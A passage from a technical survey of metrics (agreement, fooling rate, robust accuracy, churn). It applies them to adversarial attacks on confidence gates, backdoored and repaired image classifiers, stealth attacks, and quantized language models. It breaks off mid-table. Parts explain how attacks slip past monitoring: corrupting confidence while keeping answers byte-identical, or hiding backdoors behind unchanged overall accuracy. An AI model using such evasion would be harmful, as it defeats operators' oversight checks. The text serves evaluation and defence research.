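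Reweighting changes the size of the damage, but not whether the gate is worse than no gate. Without a gate, accuracy is π. The formula gives less than π exactly when r is smaller than w, that is, when the gate accepts a smaller share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The same condition puts accuracy below 50% in the balanced pool. The attack on the gate itself made the gate worse than no gate in all 12 combinations, and the attack on word probabilities did so in 8. In the other 4, the gate still helped. For Gemma on GQA, the attack on word probabilities lowered accuracy among accepted answers from 93.8% to 90.1% at the normal error rate, compared with 75.2% without a gate.

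By the same calculation, the InternVL gate would accept about 27% of POPE answers at the normal error rate before the attack and 26–29% under it, but many more of the answers accepted under attack would be wrong. An operator who monitored only how often the gate defers might therefore not notice the attack.

These gate results apply to an attacker who knows which answers are right. An attacker who doesn't know this would probably do less damage, because the ranking reversed less completely without that knowledge.

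### What access the attack needs

A gate could instead take its confidence from a second model that is given the picture, the question and the first model's answer. Over 12 pairs of models, the second model's AUROC averaged 0.655 on clean pictures and 0.571 on pictures altered to attack only the first model. It fell to 0.480 when the attacker could repeatedly query the second model's confidence score, and to 0.287 when the attacker had full access to both models. That last attack still kept the first model's answers byte-identical.

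The attacker has to compute a separate alteration for each picture, using the model's internal calculations. Pictures altered for one model lowered the AUROC of another model's word probabilities by at most 0.05, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the model they targeted. A single alteration applied to all pictures did little more damage than random noise, unlike the universal sponge attack on spiking networks. The threat is therefore greatest when the model's weights are public and the attacker controls the picture.

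Compressing the pictures before the model sees them is a partial defence. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the range over which the attack could move P(IK) by between a quarter and two thirds. But it also changed 3–36% of the model's answers, whereas the main attack changed only 0.3%.

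## Backdoored and repaired models: which models are compared, and on which inputs

The attacks on explanations and confidence change only the input, whereas a backdoor changes the model. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored bird app might answer "pigeon" whenever a photograph has a small yellow square in one corner, and name birds as before in all other photographs.

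Since the input stays the same, agreement here compares two models. The clean prediction is the original model's answer. With f for the original model and g for the altered one,

agreement = P[g(x) = f(x)]

The bound on the change in accuracy still applies, but the figure means little unless the reader knows which two models the researchers compared and whether the inputs contained the trigger.

| Models compared | Inputs | What the agreement figure measures |
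|---|---|---|
| Original and backdoored | Ordinary | Side effects of the backdoor |
| Original and backdoored | With trigger | How far the backdoor takes over (low if it works) |
| Original and a harmless variant | Ordinary | Effect of a change that plants no backdoor |
| Backdoored, before and after repair | Ordinary | Side effects of the repair, including corrected errors |

### Clean accuracy as evidence of stealth

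Most papers on backdoors report two figures, clean accuracy and attack success rate. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) define both for text classifiers in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, counting only inputs whose true label is another class. They reason that people are less likely to notice a backdoor if it barely affects clean accuracy. This is sensible if the person checking has a labelled test set and knows roughly what accuracy to expect.

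*How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) calls clean accuracy a measure of "global consistency" and contrasts it with "instance-wise consistency", which compares the outputs of the original and backdoored models on each input. It credits Zhang and colleagues with first pointing out that a backdoored model can have about the same clean accuracy as the original but give different predictions on individual inputs. Its instance-wise measures compare probabilities or logits (the raw class scores that a classifier converts to probabilities), so they also detect changes that leave the top class the same.

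### A high agreement figure for a harmless copy

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracy and agreement, but the agreement figures are not for the backdoored model. The study uses three versions of each image classifier: the original, a backdoored version, and a reference version to which the researchers added only random noise. They use the reference, which has no backdoor, as the harmless case when they test whether detectors can pick out the backdoored version.

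An appendix table lists the accuracy of the original and reference models, and the agreement between them, for three network designs on three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Averaged over ten runs, agreement ranges from 97.17% to 99.97%.

The main results give the backdoored version's accuracy. The last column below shows the limits for two accuracies, applied to the original and backdoored models.

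| Dataset and model | Agreement, original and reference | Accuracy, original → backdoored | Possible agreement, original and backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 97.17% | 80.2% → 74.1% | 54.3–93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.53% | 86.8% → 78.3% | 65.1–91.5% |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 98.48% | 91.1% → 85.2% | 76.3–94.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 99.85% | 94.3% → 85.2% | 79.5–90.9% |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 98.78% | 88.7% → 80.8% | 69.5–92.1% |
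| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.96% | 94.4% → 87.4% | 81.8–93.0% |

In every row, the reference agrees with the original more often than the backdoored model could. The 99.85% figure for ResNet-18 on SVHN is at least nine points higher than the backdoored model's agreement. The third design, a vision transformer, lost much less accuracy: 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on SVHN and 0.4 on GTSRB.

The paper's abstract and introduction also understate the largest accuracy loss. They give 8 and 8.5 points respectively, but ResNet-18 lost 9.1 points on SVHN. Choudhary and colleagues describe clean performance as preserved across all three designs, but that model's error rate rose from 5.7% to 14.8%, which someone with a labelled test set and the original accuracy figure would probably notice.

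On images with the trigger, the original and the backdoored model should disagree, and the published figures give an upper limit on how often they agree. On CIFAR-10, the original ConvNet assigns 0.3% of these images to the attacker's class and the backdoored one assigns 99.5%, so the two agree on at most 0.8%. For ConvNet on SVHN, the limit is 53.1%, because the original assigns 28.6% of the images to that class and the backdoored model assigns 75.5%.

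The reference itself shows how changes in predictions can cancel out in accuracy. For ConvNet on CIFAR-10, noise changed 2.83% of predictions, but accuracy fell by only 0.24 points, from 80.25% to 80.01%. On the 10,000 test images, that is about 283 changed predictions and a net loss of 24 correct ones. Choudhary and colleagues mistakenly write that their agreement measure also counts a disagreement when both models reach the correct label "by different routes"; two models that both give the true label agree.

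### When the top class cannot change

The appendix also tests a condition that guarantees an unchanged prediction. Let the margin be the gap between the highest logit and the second highest in the original model, and let Δ be the largest change in any logit between the two models. The prediction stays the same if

Δ < margin / 2

Suppose the bird app gives "robin" a logit of 6 and "sparrow" 4, with every other species lower. The margin is 2. If every logit changes by less than 1, "robin" stays above 5 and every other species stays below 5, so the app still predicts "robin". The same reasoning applies when an attacker changes the input instead of the model.

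The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If "robin" rises from 6 to 9 and the other logits don't change, Δ is 3 and the condition fails, even though "robin" now wins by more. The prediction is at risk only if the leading logit falls relative to another one, and random noise seldom lowers the first while raising the second.

For ConvNet on CIFAR-10, the condition held for 76.6% of test images, but 97.2% kept their predictions. Because the condition guarantees an unchanged prediction, all the changes must have occurred among the other 23.4% of images, and only about one in eight of those had a changed prediction. For ResNet-18, the condition held for 96.8% to 98.9% of images, depending on the dataset, which is much closer to the measured agreement.

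A large average margin doesn't ensure that the condition holds, because the condition depends on each image's margin relative to how far that image's logits move. ConvNet's average margin was 10.8 on GTSRB and 3.7 on CIFAR-10, yet the condition held for only 79.1% of the GTSRB images, hardly more than on CIFAR-10.

The condition is useful when a proof limits how far the logits can move on untested inputs. A researcher who has run both models on an image doesn't need it, because they can compare the answers directly. Choudhary and colleagues use the condition with such a proof to argue that the noisy reference computes essentially the same function as the original. Their proof allows exceptions on a small share of inputs, so it doesn't support their stronger statement that noise cannot change the label "on any input", and the 283 changed predictions contradict that statement.

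### Harm confined to a rare class

As with the kingfishers in the bird app, overall accuracy and overall agreement can both stay high while a model fails on one class. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, states the limit for accuracy. If an attack affects only one class, and that class makes up a share β of the data, then

accuracy drop ≤ β

Dahme tested a classifier that identifies vehicles at Melbourne road junctions by their sound. Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings and cars make up 84.4%. After Dahme corrupted some training labels, the classifier misclassified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, on average over three training runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before the attack.

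The model misclassifies ordinary trucks, so this is not a backdoor in the strict sense. Dahme also tried a version with a trigger, and the model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars with or without the trigger. "Attack success" here therefore differs from the measure Kirci and Gursoy define, which applies only to inputs with the trigger.

If the clean model had recognised nearly all trucks, misclassifying almost all of them after the attack would have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.5 points. Accuracy did not change, so either the model improved by about as much on other vehicles, or it already recognised few trucks before the attack. Dahme does not give the clean model's accuracy on trucks. Overall accuracy was also a weak test of this classifier, since a model that always answered "car" would score 84.4%.

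The bound does not prove Dahme's conclusion that attacks on rare classes are "provably invisible" to anyone who monitors overall accuracy. The bound limits the size of the drop, but whether a drop of 2.5 points is noticeable depends on the size of the test set. With 100,000 labelled recordings, the sampling error in an accuracy of 87.6% would be about ±0.2 points.

Dahme also defines β as the class's share of the training data, but accuracy depends on its share of the test data. If a tester collected equal numbers of all six vehicle types, trucks would make up 16.7% of the test set, and misclassifying them could lower accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points. A balanced test set is therefore a simple way to reveal this kind of harm.

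Overall agreement would have helped only slightly. According to Dahme's results, the clean model called approximately 0% of trucks cars, so at least 95.7% of the truck predictions changed. Those changes alone make up

0.027 × 0.957 ≈ 2.6%

of all predictions, so overall agreement was at most 97.4%. The two equal accuracies would have allowed 100%. But a figure of 97.4% would not alarm anyone who knew that the image networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues disagreed on 8% of images after ordinary retraining.

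Among trucks, agreement was at most 4.3%. The "approximately 0%" is surprisingly low for a model that misclassifies one recording in eight, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. Even if the clean model had classified half the trucks as cars, agreement on trucks would be at most 54.3%.

### Harm from repairing a backdoored model

An operator who knows that a model contains a backdoor may try to remove it without retraining from scratch. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how such repairs affect predictions on ordinary inputs. They compared repaired models with the backdoored model before repair, because the operator wants to keep that model's performance on ordinary inputs.

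Song and colleagues chose each repaired model the way an operator following normal practice would. They kept only versions in which the trigger worked on at most 10% of images, then took the one with the highest overall accuracy. They looked at individual classes only after making that choice, and averaged the results over up to three repetitions.

In one CIFAR-10 test, repair lowered overall accuracy by 2.05 points, but the worst-affected class lost 13.80 points. The gap was larger in two tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The agreement limits in the table are calculated from the published accuracy losses. RNP, ANP and D3 are the repair methods.

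| Repair | Change in overall accuracy | Loss in the worst class | Overall agreement at most | Agreement in the worst class at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP, CIFAR-10 | −2.05 points | 13.80 points | 97.5% | 86.2% |
| ANP, CIFAR-100 | −1.91 points | 52.00 points | 96.9% | 48.0% |
| D3, CIFAR-100 | +0.72 points | 25.00 points | 94.8% | 75.0% |

The limits on overall agreement also use the published average loss in accuracy among the worst-affected fifth of the classes. In the CIFAR-10 test, that fifth is two classes, which lost 11.35 points on average. Each class supplies a tenth of the images, so together they lowered overall accuracy by 2.27 points. Since overall accuracy fell by only 2.05 points, the other eight classes must have raised it by a net 0.22 points. At least 2.27% + 0.22% = 2.49% of predictions therefore changed.

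Song and colleagues identify two ways overall accuracy hides a loss in one class. The first is dilution, where a large loss in one class barely changes the total. If one of 100 equally large classes loses 52 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.52 points. The second is compensation, where gains in some classes cancel losses in others. Compensation does not affect agreement, but dilution does, because one class of 100 contributes only 1% of the predictions.

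The D3 repair involves a lot of compensation. Overall accuracy rose, which on its own would suggest an improvement. Overall agreement was at most 94.8%, so the repair changed more than one prediction in 20, but that figure doesn't show whether the changes were corrections or new errors, or that one class lost a quarter of its images. The CIFAR-10 test involves little compensation, and overall agreement would give almost no warning beyond the drop in accuracy.

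An operator cannot avoid this problem by checking only the class the attacker chose. In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, that class was not the worst affected in any repetition. Different repair methods also tended to harm different classes. When Song and colleagues compared the sets of most affected classes under pairs of repair methods, the median overlap was 0.22, where 1 means identical sets.

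But the worst of 100 results will look bad partly by chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair changes the correctness of ten images in every class, with gains and losses equally likely. The net change per class then has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the worst class would typically lose about 8, even though the repair did not single out any class. A worst-class loss of 9 or 10 points, which several repairs in the study produced, is therefore only weak evidence that a repair harmed some classes more than others. Losses of 25 and 52 points are far too large to explain by chance in this way.

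### Agreement per class

Overall agreement is the average of the agreement in each class, weighted by the class's share of the inputs. If overall agreement is A and a class has share β, then

agreement in the class ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / β

Agreement in a class is lowest when every changed prediction falls in that class. With 97.5% overall agreement on CIFAR-10, agreement in one class could be as low as 75%. With 97.4% on the vehicle recordings, agreement on trucks could be as low as about 4%, which is what Dahme's figures imply. Overall agreement would have to be at least 99.73% to guarantee 90% agreement on trucks.

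Reporting agreement separately for each class avoids this problem. It also reveals corrections and new errors that cancel out within a class, which per-class accuracy and the loss that Song and colleagues measure both miss. The class losses in their study are therefore lower limits on how many predictions changed. But a repair that only corrects errors also lowers agreement, so an operator still needs per-class accuracy to tell improvement from damage.

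An operator who has both models but no true labels can group the inputs by the original model's predictions. The groups have to come from the original model, because grouping by the altered model's predictions can hide disagreements. Suppose the original model classifies 40 recordings as trucks, and the altered model classifies only 2 of those 40, and no others, as trucks. Agreement is 5% among the 40 recordings that the original model classified as trucks. Among the 2 that the altered model classified as trucks, it is 100%.

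Rare classes also have few test inputs. Dahme's percentages would fit a test set of 39 trucks. If two of them kept their prediction, the 95% Wilson interval for agreement would be 1% to 17%, which is low enough to show that agreement had collapsed. If 37 kept it, the interval would be 83% to 99%, which is too wide to confirm that nearly all predictions stayed the same. The only remedy is to collect more recordings of the rare class.

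### Unchanged outputs on a validation set

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, build agreement into the definition of the attack. The owner of a model keeps a secret validation set, which is a list of inputs with the outputs that the uncompromised model gave for them. An attacker who can edit the model succeeds if its output changes by at most ε on every input in that set, and by at least Δ on one trigger input of the attacker's choice. With F for the original output, Fₐ for the altered one, V for the validation set and u′ for the trigger,

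|F(u) − Fₐ(u)| ≤ ε for every u in V

|F(u′) − Fₐ(u′)| ≥ Δ

Here Δ is a minimum change on the trigger, unlike the Δ in the margin condition. Like agreement, the definition needs no true labels. If ε is zero, the scores on the validation set don't change, so agreement there is 100%. If ε is positive, the predicted class could still change on an input with a small margin. Only one class's score changes in this setting, so the margin can shrink by at most ε, and the predicted class stays the same wherever the margin is larger than ε.

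This requirement is much stricter than the usual one for backdoors. Tyukin and colleagues contrast it with data poisoning, which counts as successful as long as performance on the validation set stays within a margin of what the user expects. Their condition applies to each input separately, so right answers cannot make up for wrong ones, and a change on a few inputs cannot be averaged out over many.

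But the guarantee covers only the inputs in the set. If the owner drew 1,000 ordinary inputs at random and every prediction stayed the same, the Wilson interval for agreement on ordinary inputs would run from 99.6% to 100%, so the altered model could still give a different answer on nearly 4,000 out of every million. The interval is wider for rare classes. Trucks make up 2.7% of ordinary inputs, so the set would contain about 27 of them, and if all 27 kept their predictions, the interval for trucks would start at 87.5%.

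These intervals apply only to inputs drawn the same way as the validation set. They do not cover the trigger, which the attacker chooses and can submit as often as they like. A larger random sample of ordinary inputs would narrow the intervals but would probably never include the trigger.

The definition also assumes that the owner recorded the outputs before anyone altered the model. This assumption suits a company worried that an employee might edit a model already in use. But someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor would record the backdoored model's outputs, and every later check against that record could show 100% agreement despite the backdoor.

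## Attacks that try to change the prediction

The best-known adversarial attacks aim to change a model's answers, whereas a backdoor has to leave its answers to ordinary inputs alone. Papers on these adversarial attacks often report the share of changed answers, called the fooling rate, as the success rate. The fooling rate is one minus agreement, so these attacks aim for low agreement. Other papers measure success differently, and figures for the same attack on the same model can differ by a factor of two or more.

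### Three definitions of success

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sort the three definitions of an adversarial example mentioned earlier by what they compare the attacked prediction with. Write y(x) for the true label of the clean input and y(x′) for the true label of the attacked one. The attack succeeds under

prediction change if f(x′) ≠ f(x)

corrupted instance if f(x′) ≠ y(x)

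error region if f(x′) ≠ y(x′)

Suppose the bird app correctly identifies the robin in the photograph, and an attacker then edits the photograph so heavily that it shows a sparrow. If the app now answers "sparrow", the attack succeeds under the first two definitions, although that answer is correct. If the app still answers "robin", the attack succeeds only under the third. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the third definition because only it guarantees that the model is wrong about the input it receives.

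The three definitions coincide if the clean prediction is correct and the alteration doesn't change the true label, because f(x), y(x) and y(x′) are then all the same label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". If only truth proximity holds, the second and third definitions still coincide, but prediction change differs from both. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) write in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification. That is reasonable for small alterations to images the model classifies correctly, but a classifier with 80% accuracy fails the first condition on one image in five.

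Diochnos and colleagues show how much the definitions can differ by studying rules that return "yes" only if every item on a list is present. Suppose a machine is ready when switches 1 and 2 are on, but a model has learned that switches 1 to 20 must all be on. Each switch starts on or off at random. The table gives the average number of switches an attacker must flip, calculated for this example.

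| Definition | Average flips needed |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | 10 |
| Corrupted instance | about 7.75 |
| Error region | about 1 |

To change the model's prediction, the attacker usually has to turn on every switch that is off. To make the model wrong, they only need to turn on whichever of switches 1 and 2 is off. The machine then becomes ready, but the model still predicts "not ready". The corrupted-instance figure is lower than the first because the model is already wrong whenever the machine starts ready, so those cases need no flips. By the first definition, the model appears robust only because its prediction stays the same when the correct answer changes.

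Altered inputs rarely have labels of their own, so researchers usually assume truth proximity instead of using the third definition. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption on a small scale in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 74% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks, and they asked people to classify altered images that had fooled it. They estimate that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some altered images no longer fit their original labels. If so, perhaps 10 of the network's 26 percentage points of error come from such images.

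### Fooling rate, error under attack and clean error

The limits that two accuracies place on agreement, derived earlier, also link the fooling rate to error under attack, which is one minus accuracy under attack:

error under attack ≤ clean error + fooling rate

fooling rate ≤ clean error + error under attack

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 photographs to make the bird app misname them. Before the attack, the app names 800 correctly. The attack changes 200 answers from right to wrong, 60 from wrong to right and 40 from one wrong answer to another, which leaves 600 right answers and 100 wrong ones unchanged. Accuracy under attack is 66%.

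| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error under attack | (200 + 40 + 100) / 1,000 | 34% |
| Fooling rate | (200 + 60 + 40) / 1,000 | 30% |
| Success among initially right inputs | 200 / 800 | 25% |
| Accuracy drop | 80% − 66% | 14 points |

All four figures describe the same attack, and a paper could present any of the first three as its success rate.

### Why the direction of caution reverses

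One minus agreement is a cautious measure for an attacker who claims to leave the model's decisions intact, because it counts every changed prediction, even the harmless ones. For the same reason, it overstates the damage done by an attack that is meant to cause errors. Of the 300 photographs the attack "fooled", 60 now have the right name, 40 went from one wrong name to another, and 200 went from right to wrong. The net loss of right answers is therefore 140 photographs, or 14 percentage points of accuracy, which is less than half the fooling rate of 30%.

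The alterations that Tao and colleagues used to correct a model's mistakes are the extreme case. On one network, these alterations had a fooling rate of 90.2%, even though every prediction they changed became correct.

The accuracy drop is the most conservative of the four figures an attacker could use to claim damage, but it can understate the damage. An attacker who knows the true labels could avoid correcting any of the 200 misnamed photographs by leaving them alone. Accuracy would then fall to 60%, a drop of 20 points. Error under attack overstates the damage because it includes the 100 mistakes that the app made in the same way before the attack.

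### All inputs, or only those first classified correctly

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) made the fooling rate a common measure with *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They looked for a single faint pattern that would change a network's prediction on most photographs, and defined the "fooling ratio" as the share of images whose predicted label the pattern changes. They measured it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, including those the network already misclassified. The ratio ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks, using patterns that changed each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

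Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' abstract describes the images as "misclassified with high probability", a claim about errors that the second inequality only weakly supports. If a network were wrong on 40% of clean images, a fooling ratio of 93.3% would guarantee an error rate under attack of only 53.3%. The true error rates were probably far higher, because they found that their patterns pushed most images into a few dominant classes. A misclassified image becomes correct only if the attack moves it into its true class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. "Misclassified" is therefore probably accurate for most of the images whose predictions changed, but some of them were already misclassified before the attack.

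Later work defends using the clean prediction as the standard. *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (2019) calls the same quantity the "universal evasion rate" and explicitly sets the true labels aside, because it studies how small changes to the input affect the model's original predictions. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) extends the idea to tasks other than classification. It takes the task's usual score for comparing an output with the correct answer, and replaces the correct answer with the clean output. For classification, this gives the ordinary fooling rate.

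Many recent papers instead divide by the inputs that the model first got right. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process sound, video and text, does this so that its success rate is not "inflated by baseline model errors". *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives a similar reason. In the bird example this figure is 25%, compared with a fooling rate of 30%. The two are related by

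fooling rate = clean accuracy × share of right predictions changed + clean error × share of wrong predictions changed

which here is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%. The fooling rate is the higher of the two whenever wrong predictions change more readily than right ones, as they did under the universal energy attack on spiking networks. If the attacker leaves wrong predictions alone, the fooling rate is the lower one, at 20%.

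Measures with the same name can have different denominators. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the term "fooling rate", but counts only predictions that change from right to wrong and divides by the number of inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. It then averages this rate across classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Its figures are therefore not comparable with those in the paper it cites.

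An attack success rate that counts only the inputs a model originally classified correctly can be misleading when clean accuracy is low. If a model is right on only 100 of 1,000 inputs and an attack makes it misclassify 90 of those, the success rate is 90%, but accuracy falls by only nine percentage points, from 10% to 1%. The success rate accurately describes how fragile the correct predictions are, but it is not the share of all decisions affected.

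*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) points out that the fooling rate, with either denominator, also ignores what the new label is. An attack that makes a model label every robin a sparrow scores the same as one that makes it label every robin a fire engine, though a person would spot the second error much more easily and it might do a different kind of harm.

### Robust accuracy

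People who defend models usually report robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines as the share of inputs on which the classifier gives the true label under every permitted alteration. Its public leaderboard ranks models by this measure. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one limit allows each colour value to change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The limits come from earlier work and are chosen so that the true label should stay the same.

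Robust accuracy is measured over all inputs, but an attack cannot raise it by correcting mistakes. Making no change is one of the permitted alterations, so an input that the model gets wrong at the start already counts as a failure. In the bird example, robust accuracy could be at most 60%, even though accuracy under that particular attack was 66%. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) lists two quantities that differ in this way. The "attack failure rate" requires only that the attack produce no wrong answer, which gives 66%. "Adversarial accuracy" also requires the clean prediction to be right, which gives 60%.

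Nobody can check every permitted change to an image on a large network, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the same point but still uses AutoAttack for its measurements.

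Success rates also depend on whether researchers count each attack separately or count an image as broken if any of several attacks breaks it. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images, reports both rates. Suppose researchers prepare five altered versions of each of 100 inputs. For 20 of the inputs, exactly one version causes an error, and for the other 80, none does. The attack succeeds on 20% of inputs but with only 4% of versions (20 of 500). The benchmark also reports a stricter rate that counts a successful version only if it passes a check that the label still applies, which brings the measure closer to the error-region definition.

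In April 2026, the first entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. From these two numbers a reader can calculate the other measures:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Error under attack | 57.3% |
| Success among initially right inputs | 43.3% |
| Accuracy drop | 32.6 points |
| Share of predictions an attacker could change | 32.6–57.3% |

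The last row is a range because robust accuracy doesn't measure whether an attacker could change the network's wrong answers. The range is 24.8 percentage points wide because the network misclassified 24.8% of the images before any attack.

*RobustBlack* (2024) prefers the attack's success rate on inputs the model initially classifies correctly, because robust accuracy mixes a model's resistance to attack with its ordinary accuracy. Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 90% to 45% and another's from 60% to 45%. Their robust accuracies are equal, but the attack makes half of the first model's correct answers wrong and a quarter of the second's. The models are equally good for deployment under that attack, but the difference matters for studying the attack itself. The success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only if the model makes no errors on clean inputs.

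### Changing predictions while keeping the dataset's statistics

An attack that changes most predictions can still be designed to avoid detection. The time-series attack described earlier leaves the explanation unchanged, while CONSERVAttack, an attack on classifiers in particle physics, is designed to preserve the statistics of the data. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) presents CONSERVAttack as a way to test physicists' checks. Physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions and use them on real ones. To find faults in the simulation, they compare the distribution of each feature and the correlations between pairs of features in the simulated and real data.

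Most attacks limit how far each input can move. CONSERVAttack limits how far the whole dataset moves, so a large change to one event is acceptable if the distributions and correlations stay nearly the same. Bechtle and colleagues measure success by the fooling ratio, with all events in the denominator, and concealment by two further figures. The first is the Jensen–Shannon distance between a feature's clean distribution p and its attacked distribution q. With m for the average of the two distributions and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is

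√((D(p, m) + D(q, m)) / 2)

Identical distributions have a distance of zero. If half the events lie above some value of a feature, moving another 2% of events above it gives a distance of about 0.014, using natural logarithms and only two groups, the events above the value and those below it. The second figure is the overall change in the table of correlations relative to the size of the original table.

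The attacks targeted two small networks, each trained ten times from different random starting points. One separates Higgs boson events from background, and the other identifies whether a jet (a spray of particles) came from a top quark or a W boson.

| Task | Features | Mean fooling ratio | Jensen–Shannon distance | Relative change in correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 30 | 0.89 | below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | below 0.2 |
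| Jets | 87 | 0.675 | 0.045 on average | 0.182 on average |

Agreement on the Higgs task is therefore only 11%. This does not expose the attack, because the physicist has no clean predictions to compare with and looks at the inputs instead. The two concealment figures are less conclusive than the fooling ratio. Bechtle and colleagues acknowledge that they have no threshold for statistical significance and judge the match by looking at plots. With 87 features, a relative change of 0.182 also means that correlations moved by a root mean square of at least 0.02, which a large enough sample could reveal.

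A physicist might also notice the changed predictions from the overall share of events labeled as signal. If the classifier labels 30% of clean events as signal and the attack changes 89% of the predictions in each class, that share rises to about 66%. Physicists compare a classifier's outputs on real and simulated events, but usually in separate validation regions of the data. Bechtle and colleagues argue that the region where the classifier is used for the analysis could contain faults that the validation regions lack.

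The fooling ratio does not give the number of new errors. If clean accuracy on the Higgs task were 85%, accuracy under attack could be anywhere from 4% to 26% at a fooling ratio of 0.89. But Bechtle and colleagues want an upper limit on how much undetected faults in a simulation could distort a result. Although this attack tries to change predictions, the fooling ratio is the cautious choice for that purpose because it is never smaller than the drop in accuracy.

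A neural network can detect altered events even when their statistics look acceptable to a physicist. Bechtle and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish clean events from altered ones, and tested it mainly on alterations computed for separately trained copies of the classifier. On the Higgs task, these alterations had an average fooling ratio of about 0.7, which fell to between 0.05 and 0.08 after the researchers discounted the events that the detector caught.

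This "corrected" ratio also depends on which events the denominator includes. In a toy example with two features, the fooling ratio was 0.354 and the detector caught 56.8% of altered events. The published corrected ratio is 0.153, which equals 0.354 × (1 − 0.568), so the caught events evidently remain in the denominator as failed attacks. Removing them from the denominator too would have left the ratio at about 0.354, assuming the detector caught successful and unsuccessful alterations equally often. The detector also rejected 21% of clean events in the toy example and about 20% on the jet task at strict settings.

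## Changed predictions without an attacker: compressed models

Predictions also change when nobody attacks the model. Companies often compress a neural network before deploying it so that it needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. One common method, quantization, stores the network's internal numbers with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, rounding each to one of 256 or 16 values. This rounding changes some predictions, although it isn't meant to. An attack with 97% agreement looks less disruptive if ordinary compression of the same model leaves only 96% of predictions unchanged.

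As with backdoored models, agreement here is between the original model and the altered one.

### Similar accuracy, different answers

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as a measure of what compression does to a language model. They compared models with their compressed versions on seven sets of questions, using six quantization methods. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original model's. But with every method except one mild 8-bit one, many answers flipped, often 5% or more and in one case 13.6%.

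Flips in this sense are the same as churn, because Dutta and colleagues left out changes from one wrong answer to another. They reasoned that users may care less about those changes, and that two models seldom produce the same wrong text when they write free answers. Including such changes on multiple-choice questions would have raised their figures by 19–43%, with the largest increase on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Churn of 10% there would mean that about 14% of predictions changed, so agreement would be about 86% rather than 90%.

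Removing whole layers from a model barely changed its accuracy on MMLU at first, but churn rose almost in a straight line with the number of layers removed. Compressed models with high churn also did noticeably worse than the originals in a test of free conversation, so changed predictions that cancel out in accuracy can still be a sign of damage on other tasks.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

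Compression corrects about as many answers as it spoils. This is odd because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and on a question with four options, a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

Dutta and colleagues give the explanation suggested earlier for the spiking networks, that wrong answers usually have a smaller probability lead over the next option and so change more easily. On MMLU, the gap in probability between the top two options of Llama2-70B, an open language model, averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

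Gains equal losses when

clean accuracy × share of right answers changed = clean error × share of wrong answers changed × share of those that become right

If half of Llama2-70B's changed wrong answers became right, the model would gain as many correct answers as it lost at a clean accuracy of 57%. At higher accuracy, it would lose more than it gained unless its wrong answers changed at an even higher rate.

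*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports counts that let us check this on more accurate models. Blagojevich and Sunderland compressed Clef-flash and Clef, two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a fixed list, and tested them on 31,275 public questions. They call every changed prediction a "flip", so their figures include changes from one wrong answer to another. Q4_K_M and NVFP4 are 4-bit formats.

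| Model and format | Changed predictions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Accuracy drop | Agreement |
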